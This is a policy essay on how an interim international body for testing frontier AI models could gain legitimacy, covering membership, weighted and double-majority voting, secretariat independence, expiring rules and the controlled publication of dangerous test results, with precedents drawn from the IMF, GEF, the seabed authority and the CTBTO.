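| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persistently violate the least disputed human rights | Do inspections and searches respect the rights of researchers and other citizens? |
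| Comparative benefit | It provides something that a feasible alternative would not provide much better | Do joint tests add anything to the work of national institutes? |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals | Does the body stay within its mandate and close when it should? |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and contest its goals and whom it answers to | Can a non-member learn why the body chose a particular risk threshold? |

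An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the three middle requirements it meets and the better it meets them, and an exceptional benefit can sometimes excuse a failure on another requirement. The first requirement is also a presumption, so one democracy's refusal would not be decisive.

By this standard, a body could be legitimate with unequal votes or fail with equal ones. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and whose 53 elected members included notorious human rights abusers. They also describe research finding that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The IMF's rules provided for unequal votes but not for this favouritism, which damaged the institution's integrity.

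A small body can serve its members well without being accountable to others its decisions affect. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mostly to its largest donors. An interim AI body could likewise give the American and Chinese governments careful reports, follow their instructions and accept their audits, while the people most exposed to its mistakes had no way to question it, and more reports to those two governments would not give them one.

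The Complex Standard also limits what critics can demand. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the means to perform it. Some governments will probably want an AI body to share computing power and train their scientists. Both may be worth doing, but a body set up to test models would not become illegitimate by leaving them to others. But if its founders had promised this help in order to persuade poorer countries to sign, failing to provide it would be a breach of integrity.

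The standard presumes that democratic states must consent, but no AI agreement would achieve much without China, which is not a democracy. Under the standard, China's consent adds nothing directly to the body's right to decide and counts only because the body can do more good with China as a member. A council of the United States and China would have the support of only one democracy, however effective it was. To meet the first requirement, it would need the continuing support of other democratic states, including many with no frontier AI developer.

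An interim body also has no record, so outsiders can judge its benefits only by its plans. Buchanan and Keohane count a better alternative against an institution only if states could adopt the alternative without excessive transition costs. Large investments raise those costs by locking states in, so the comparison is fairest before the interim body makes its first one.

Secrecy creates a further problem. Buchanan and Keohane want a strong presumption of openness, though they accept exceptions. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, since the refusal itself is grounds for suspicion. An AI testing body would have good reason to withhold some information, because a detailed report on how a model helps to make a pathogen could be dangerous. It would have no such reason to hide its voting record, its budget or the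 argument for a risk threshold, so withholding those would justify suspicion.

Some talks could also stay private. Buchanan and Keohane cite research suggesting that delegates who bargain in public are more likely to take aggressive positions that put an agreement at risk. But the interim body would have to publish its reasons while outsiders still had time to object.

### What the public values

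Legitimacy in the sociological sense depends on what people believe, which researchers can test. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online experiment from September to November 2016 with 5,721 people: 1,586 in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines.

Participants in the treatment groups read a short, favourable description of an international organisation, for instance that it held its meetings in public or responded to crises on time. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group rated it without reading a description. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, with about 820 for each description, so differences between the groups probably came from the descriptions. Each person did this three times, for the UN's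 work on military conflict, for its work on climate change and for the IMF.

| Quality described | Average rise in confidence, in points | Where the effect was also significant on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 | IMF and UN security work |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 | IMF |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 | IMF and UN security work |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 | IMF |
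| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 | IMF |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 | None |

All six qualities raised confidence across the three rounds combined. The effects were modest, though the largest was about the same size as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group. Equal say had the smallest effect, a quarter of a point, and was the only quality with no statistically significant effect in any single round. None of the descriptions had a significant effect for climate change.

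The experiment does not support the idea that equal votes are the main source of public confidence. An interim AI body might gain at least as much confidence by working openly and quickly. However, the ranking of the six effects is uncertain because the published results compare each group with the control group and do not show that the gaps between the effects are reliable. The smaller samples in each round also made real effects easier to miss.

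More importantly, Dellmuth and colleagues tested how people respond to praise for equality, not to criticism of inequality. No participant read that two countries controlled an organisation or that their own country had no vote. People generally react more strongly to bad news than to good, so learning that a voting rule is unfair could reduce confidence by more than a quarter of a point. The paper also cites a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which found that giving major states such as the United States and Russia a special say makes organisations seem less legitimate. The two findings are compatible, since people may take equality for granted and object only when they notice it is missing.

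The results may have differed between the rounds because people expect more from institutions with more power. The IMF can attach demanding conditions to its loans, whereas the UN climate convention has very limited authority. If so, the public might not much mind who voted on an AI commission's draft manuals but would care a good deal once the commission could delay a popular product. The researchers also suggest other explanations, including that people knew less about the IMF and so responded more to new information about it.

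The study did not cover AI or interim bodies. It is also ten years old, and all the interviews took place online, when little more than 40% of people in the Philippines used the internet. The researchers adjusted the samples by age, education and other characteristics, but offline citizens may still have had different views. China was not one of the four countries, so the results do not measure opinion in one of the two states that matter most to an AI agreement.

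### What surveys leave out about governments

Even a perfect survey of the public would not predict how governments behave. A foreign ministry has to consider what an organisation will cost, whether to admit its inspectors and what a rival will learn from them, while a voter can rate the organisation without considering any of these. The ministry may also support an institution that most citizens have never heard of. The experiment relied on people knowing little about how the organisations worked, but a one-sentence description of a voting rule would not influence diplomats who have spent months negotiating it.

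Public opinion could still matter at ratification, especially where a parliament or a referendum decides. Its effect would depend on whether voters cared enough about the treaty to punish politicians over it, and a small rise in average confidence doesn't show that they would. In a country without competitive elections, the government would have even less reason to follow the average view.

Governments' own conduct is more direct evidence, although it shows what they accept, not what they think is fair. Only four other states backed Russia's call for equal decision rights in the high seas commission, so most governments were apparently willing to let non-signatories lose their votes, at least when every state had been free to sign. They have accepted much greater inequality in the IMF, where many of them may one day need a loan. Governments may not be as tolerant of inequality in an interim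 AI body if it offers most members nothing comparable.

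## Which rules let an interim AI body act at the least cost to its legitimacy?

An interim AI body can use different rules for different decisions. Its founders could admit every signatory, give states with frontier developers more voting weight on financial decisions, leave measurement to specialists, and set an end date for these arrangements. Most of the available designs come from organisations outside AI. States have accepted these designs before, but nobody has tried them in an interim body that tests advanced models.

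### Who takes part

Under open membership, a state becomes a full member by signing the treaty, as in the nuclear test ban commission. This answers the complaint that a few governments write rules for everyone. That complaint is already partly justified in AI. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN members, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

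Opening an interim AI body to every state would make it less cohesive. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts institutions open to every state with clubs of like-minded governments, which accept fewer members in return for more agreement. An open AI body would include governments that disagree about what counts as misuse, and some might sign mainly to learn how the tests work. States that sign should therefore get a vote and the draft texts, but not automatic access to secret test results.

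Open membership also allows a government to vote for years on duties that it never accepts. To prevent this, the founding text could require each government to promise, on signing, to put the treaty before its parliament by a set date, perhaps within two years. A government that missed the date would keep its seat and its right to speak but lose its vote until it ratified or the other members gave it more time. The promise should cover submission to parliament, not ratification, because a government cannot guarantee how an independent parliament will vote.

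The nearest precedent is provisional membership of the International Seabed Authority, under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). A provisional member that did not pay its dues lost its membership. If a state's provisional membership ended before it became a party, its companies also lost any seabed exploration contracts it had sponsored under that membership. An AI body could apply the same rule to testing laboratories it had certified. The weak point is judging whether a state that asks for more time is acting in good faith, since members will be reluctant to punish a state whose money or cooperation they need.

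Companies, civil society groups and states that have not signed could take part as observers, which would give outsiders who bear the risks of AI a chance to be heard. In the high seas commission, for example, according to the United Nations, the European Union argued as an observer that the future secretariat should have significant autonomy in dealing with other organisations. But observers take up meeting time, and a large AI company can send more and better-prepared speakers than a patients' group. The body could limit speeches, accept written comments from anyone, and require observers to disclose who funds them.

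Membership is worth little to a ministry that cannot afford to attend meetings. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that finances environmental projects in developing countries, pays travel and living costs for council members from those countries where necessary. The money comes from its secretariat's administrative budget, as set out in its founding text, *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). Donations are less reliable. The Cali Fund, which asks companies to pay for using genetic data, had received only $6,000 from two companies since February 2025, according to allAfrica. Governments might be more generous, but delegates cannot plan travel around donations that may not arrive.

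Delegates' travel would cost a modest amount. If an AI body held four sessions a year and paid for two delegates from each of thirty countries, at $5,000 a trip, it would spend $1.2 million a year, roughly the 2025 price of 38 H100 chips. But travel money does not give delegations expertise, and trained diplomats move on to other posts. The test ban commission's task list in CTBTO includes procedures for giving individual states expert technical analysis, and an AI secretariat could offer similar briefings to delegations without specialists.

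A body of forty delegations can debate a budget but will need a smaller council to supervise staff from week to week. Elected regional seats stop the founders from filling that council with their allies. Half of the seabed authority's 36 council seats are allocated by region, with at least one for each of five regions. Six more go to developing countries with particular interests, such as island states and those with large populations. GEF's council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents one or more countries, and in a formal vote a member chosen by a group can cast each country's vote separately, so disagreements within the group still count. However, a small state may have to rely on a neighbour to pass on its objections, and regions will quarrel over the number of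 seats, as they did in the high seas talks.

### Three ways to count forty states' votes

Suppose 40 states have signed an AI treaty and share 100 weighted votes. Two frontier states have 30 votes each. Eight states that make chips or host large data centres have three each. The other 30 states share 16 votes, slightly more than half a vote each. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and every state votes.

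| Two-thirds rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any 27 states | Any 14 states |
| Weighted votes | States with at least 66.7 votes, such as both frontier states and three of the eight | States with more than 33.3 votes, such as both frontier states, or one with two of the eight |
| Double majority | At least 27 states that together have at least 66.7 votes | Any 14 states, both frontier states, or one frontier state with two of the eight |

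If all forty states have equal votes, the thirty that are neither frontier states nor chip and data-centre states have three more votes than they need to outvote the other ten. Under weighted voting alone, five governments can decide for all forty, because the two frontier states and three of the eight chip and data-centre states together have 69 votes.

A double majority requires both a set share of states and a set share of weighted votes. The frontier states and the eight total only ten states, so they also need at least 17 of the thirty. The thirty have enough states but only 16 weighted votes. Even with all eight, they would have 40 votes and still need a frontier state. Any 25 other states are enough if both frontier states agree, but if one objects, the other needs at least 32 allies.

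This rule protects states that would bear the burden of a decision from a majority that would not, and protects the majority from a few powerful states. It also makes deadlock more likely, because any group that can block a decision under either of the other two rules can also block it under this one. One frontier state and seven of the thirty would be enough to block a decision, so a frontier state could secure a veto by promising computing power to seven small countries.

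The GEF uses a double majority with a lower threshold. If its council cannot reach consensus, any member can demand a formal vote, which needs 60% of participating countries and 60% of total contributions to pass. In the 40-state example, that is 24 states and 60 weighted votes. The frontier states would meet the weighted-vote requirement by themselves but would need 22 other states to meet the country requirement. Blocking by number of states would take 17 states instead of 14, and a frontier state blocking by weighted votes would need four of the eight instead of two.

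The GEF also bases voting weight on what countries have paid, not on what they have pledged. An AI body could base weight on dues paid, equipment supplied and models already opened to inspectors. That would answer the objection that extra votes reward frontier states for duties they have not yet accepted. However, members would argue about how many votes a day of access to a model is worth. Counting only money would be simpler, but it would favour rich states that keep their laboratories closed.

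The founders could also cap the weights, as Intelsat's permanent agreement did. If the AI body capped each frontier state at 20 votes and divided the excess equally among the other 38 states, the vote of each of the thirty would nearly double. The two frontier states would then need all eight chip and data-centre states, instead of three, to reach two-thirds of the weighted votes without any of the thirty. A single frontier state would need four of the eight to block a decision. The two together could still block one unless the cap fell below 16.7 votes each, and they would probably refuse to join under a cap that low.

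A cap should be a percentage of the votes still in use, because removing one member's vote increases everyone else's share. If one frontier state missed its date for submitting the treaty to parliament and lost its vote, 70 votes would remain. The other frontier state would have 30 of them, more than a third, and could block every decision alone. Capping each member at 30% of the votes in use would reduce that state to about 17 votes out of 57 and remove its veto.

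Any formula also has to define a frontier state. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that deciding which countries lead in AI is not straightforward, and suggests considering technical ability, research infrastructure, experience of AI governance and geographical diversity. It also recommends reviewing participation criteria periodically. If the formula sets no date for recalculating the weights, today's leaders could keep their votes after falling behind, much as the IAEA's designated members could return to its board each year.

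Voting by chamber protects minorities without weighting votes. The seabed authority's council places major importers, investors, exporters and developing countries in separate chambers. A decision on substance needs a two-thirds majority and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. If the 40-state body had three chambers, the two frontier states could block a decision together, and so could five of the eight. The eight would gain the most, since under the double majority five of them have only 15 weighted votes and could not block anything. That might suit countries whose factories the treaty depends on, but it would add another veto and another dispute over which group each state belongs in.

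The founding text should also specify whether a two-thirds majority is counted from all members or only from those voting. Magliveras has shown how few governments could decide for WAICO at a poorly attended meeting. Counting all members would prevent this, but each absence would then have the same effect as a vote against.

### Different majorities for different decisions

The test ban commission makes decisions on substance harder to pass than decisions on procedure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a sharper division for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights,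 would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The proposal has nine founding countries, so any four could block a major decision.

Forethought argues that this division is more feasible and less bureaucratic because other countries would have meaningful influence over only a few decisions. The proposal's examples of major decisions concern a model's fundamental goals, its weights and its deployment, but not the budget or the choice of director. Unless the full list goes beyond these examples, the United States could choose the people who prepare every major decision.

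The weighted part of the test could also weaken, because companies could buy some of the project's equity but would have no vote. If they bought the whole 23% reserved for non-founding members, and the total included only governments' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds. Only the need for the founders' agreement would then limit the United States. An interim AI body should put the director's appointment, the first budget and any change to the voting rules on its list of major decisions from the start.

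### Independent staff and published reasons

An independent technical secretariat addresses the fear that the most powerful members will control the tests. The GEF's secretariat relies on the World Bank for administrative support but is supposed to operate independently of it. The secretariat's chief executive serves a four-year term, can serve one more, and can be dismissed only for cause. The chief executive also hires and dismisses the staff.

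Protection from dismissal would help an AI inspector resist a government that disliked a test result. But an eight-year tenure would be a mistake in an interim body, because the director could shape the permanent organisation long after the interim period ended. The director's term should end a few months after the first conference of the parties. The GEF's founders let its council meet to appoint the chief executive before the new trust fund took effect, but required consensus. An AI body with the same rule would give every member a veto over the director, so it would need an acting director in case members could not agree.

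Independence also depends on where the staff come from. If an AI body hired only nationals of signatories, as the test ban commission does, it would exclude good AI researchers from countries outside the treaty. Some GEF staff are on loan from the agencies that carry out its projects. An AI secretariat would probably also borrow staff, in its case from national safety institutes, and they might hesitate to embarrass their employers. The secretariat could require mixed teams, so that specialists from the developer's home country never tested a model alone.

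Specialists should not decide policy just because they understand the equipment. The test ban commission leaves technical work to two smaller working groups, one on verification and another on budgets and law, but these groups only make proposals, which all the signatories then consider for adoption (CTBTO).

Outsiders can challenge the body more easily if it publishes its reasons. For each important decision, it would release the text, the evidence, the votes and any dissent, with secret details removed. It should circulate drafts before the vote, because equal formal rights do little for a government that first sees the finished deal on the last night. In the World Trade Organization's "Green Room" meetings, a few major economies negotiated important texts and then presented them to everyone else. allAfrica recalls that in 1999 African ministers protested at the lack of transparency and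 refused to join the consensus, and the Seattle talks collapsed.

Someone other than the original decision-makers should review decisions. GEF's council appoints the director of its evaluation office separately from the chief executive. Any four of the 32 council members can also bring a project before the council if they think it breaks the founding text or GEF's policies. A comparable rule would let any five of the 40 AI signatories demand a review. Reviews slow the work, and signatories could use them to stall, so urgent decisions should take effect during the review unless the harm would be irreversible.

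### Rules that expire

An expiry date stops powerful states from turning emergency privileges into permanent ones. Provisional application of the 1994 seabed agreement would end on 16 November 1998 unless at least seven of the states covered by the pioneer mining scheme, including five developed ones, had accepted the agreement. An AI treaty could likewise end provisional testing on a fixed date if neither frontier state had ratified it by then.

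States that benefit from the interim terms should not be able to delay the date those terms end. Forethought describes its project treaty as an interim arrangement, which governments would replace within five years of someone developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. An expert committee might have to decide whether AGI existed. Member states that liked the interim terms would have a reason to dispute its finding, and the 2045 deadline is almost twenty years away.

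A rule that expires unless renewed can also give too much power to anyone willing to let it lapse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this problem in rules enforced by AI chips themselves. In its basic scheme, several major states or blocs must all approve each new set of rules, which lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If they cannot agree on the next set, the chips would lock down, so one state could refuse to sign until it got concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if there are only three approvers, two of them can still threaten to withhold the extension from the third.

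An interim AI body could use different rules for extending safety work and extending privileges. A simple majority, 21 of the 40 states, could keep agreed tests running for another six months. Extending the extra votes held by the two states with frontier developers would need approval from at least 20 of the other 38, so the two could not extend their own advantage. They might object that a majority could remove their protection just as the hardest decisions arrived. The double majority could still apply to budgets, with the two states' weights reduced to a level agreed in the founding text.

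To deal with lock-in, a readoption rule would make every interim decision lapse after the first conference of the parties unless the parties adopted it again. The test ban's manuals already need such approval, and this rule would extend it to all decisions. The 1994 seabed agreement required the new authority only to "take into account" the earlier commission's drafts on seabed mining. But the authority still had to honour the pioneer investors' claims, which were harder to set aside because companies had spent millions on them.

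The majority needed for readoption affects who benefits from the rule. If all 40 states became parties and readoption needed two-thirds, any 14 could make a good inspection manual lapse by withholding their votes. If the manual instead stayed in force until two-thirds voted to change it, any 14 could keep a bad one in place. Requiring a simple majority of 21 votes to readopt avoids both problems. The conference should also allow a short grace period, perhaps six months, so that inspectors still have a manual while governments rewrite it.

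Readoption cannot erase what inspectors have learned about a model or make a finished laboratory cheap to move. Long contracts would need a clause allowing the conference to cancel them, and suppliers would charge more for that risk. The body should rent buildings and computing power where it can, even if buying would be cheaper over ten years.

### Four decisions in the forty-state body

These designs could fit together in the 40-state body as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

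| Decision | Who decides | What happens if members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a budget | 27 states with two-thirds of the weighted votes | 21 states can continue the previous budget for one year, without an increase |
| Setting a test standard | Specialists propose the method; 27 states, with equal votes, recommend the danger threshold | The secretariat reports scores without declaring a pass or failure |
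| Requesting access to a model | The secretariat, unless members cancel the request within seven days | The request goes to the home state and the developer, who may refuse if they have no duty to accept |
| Publishing a dangerous result | A nine-member committee with cleared staff | A short public notice appears after 30 days |

The double majority suits budgets best, because the states that pay the most and the states affected by the programme both need some control. It also gives the two frontier states a joint veto over new spending. Continuing the old budget until a new one passes prevents them from closing the body by refusing to vote, although it cannot force them to pay. The founding resolution would have to set the first year's budget, since there would be no earlier one to continue.

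A test standard combines a technical method with a political judgement about acceptable risk, so each part needs its own procedure. Specialists can propose the method, publish it for comment and revise it, and the signatories can then approve it by a simple majority. Governments should set the threshold for acceptable risk themselves.

Equal votes suit the risk threshold while it is only a recommendation. Frontier states should be able to explain the burden it would impose and publish a dissent, but a veto would give too much weight to the state most willing to accept danger. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that when chip rules need unanimous approval, the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines the risk tolerance of the whole system. If the signatories agreed to make the threshold binding before entry into force, the double majority would be safer, because a rule that both frontier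 states rejected would be very hard to enforce.

Requests for access often cannot wait for a full debate. The seabed agreement has a useful procedure for approving exploration plans, though its setting is very different. When the technical commission recommends a plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

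A 60-day period would use up all the time before the release of a model due in two months. An AI secretariat could instead send a request after seven days unless 27 states cancelled it, including both frontier states, at least five of the eight and at least 16 of the thirty. A frontier state could not block a request to its own developer by itself. It could still refuse access if it had not accepted a binding duty to grant it, but it would have to give a public reason.

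This procedure lets members object instead of requiring them all to approve, which is faster but less inclusive. Seven days may not be enough for a small ministry to find an expert, so in practice the secretariat would have control. To limit that power, members could agree in advance which models qualify, how many requests the secretariat may send each year and what evidence it must give. A frontier state would probably demand such limits anyway, to prevent repeated searches for its companies' secrets.

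Inclusion and secrecy conflict most sharply over publication. Suppose testers find that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. They should warn the developer and its home government at once, without waiting for a vote. Sending the full result to every signatory would treat members equally but would also spread the dangerous information.

As a hypothetical example, if three officials in each of 40 countries read the report, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 70%. With two officials from each of nine committee members, it falls to about 17%. Real officials differ in how careful they are, and one country's security failure could expose several of them, but having fewer readers would still reduce the risk.

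The nine-member committee could include both frontier states, two of the eight, and five states from different regions, elected by the thirty. A member would give evidence but not vote if the model came from its territory. The other signatories would receive a summary of the danger and the recommended precautions, without the instructions that made the result dangerous. An independent reviewer with full access could check whether the committee was using safety as an excuse to protect a company.

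After 30 days the secretariat would publish a notice naming the model and the type of danger, unless the committee voted to delay it for another 30 days. Each further delay would need a new vote. A delay might be needed to give the developer time to fix the model, since even a vague notice could attract people who wanted to misuse it. But an open-ended delay would leave hospitals and governments unable to prepare. If the developer had given access voluntarily, the contract would have to permit the notice before testing began, so some developers would refuse to sign.

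### Choices that remain political

Whether a frontier state should get 30 votes or 20 depends on what the frontier states will accept, how much other countries need their cooperation, and how much inequality those countries think is fair. No voting formula can settle it. The same applies to the cut-off between the eight and the thirty. A government with one large data centre would have several times as many votes in the higher group, so it would have good reason to dispute the definition.

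Urgency is also a matter of judgement. Giving 40 governments seven days to object might be dangerously slow if a model could cause harm tomorrow, or needlessly hasty if the developer could safely wait three months. The secretariat could publish its estimate of the danger and the evidence for it, but members would still have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the certainty of excluding most governments from a decision.

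The rules also cannot guarantee that powerful states will accept being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to seek a veto because other states could otherwise join together to outvote them. They add that states might accept a supermajority if each was unsure enough whether it would be outvoted. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on the rules for access and publication before they know whose model will fail the first serious test.
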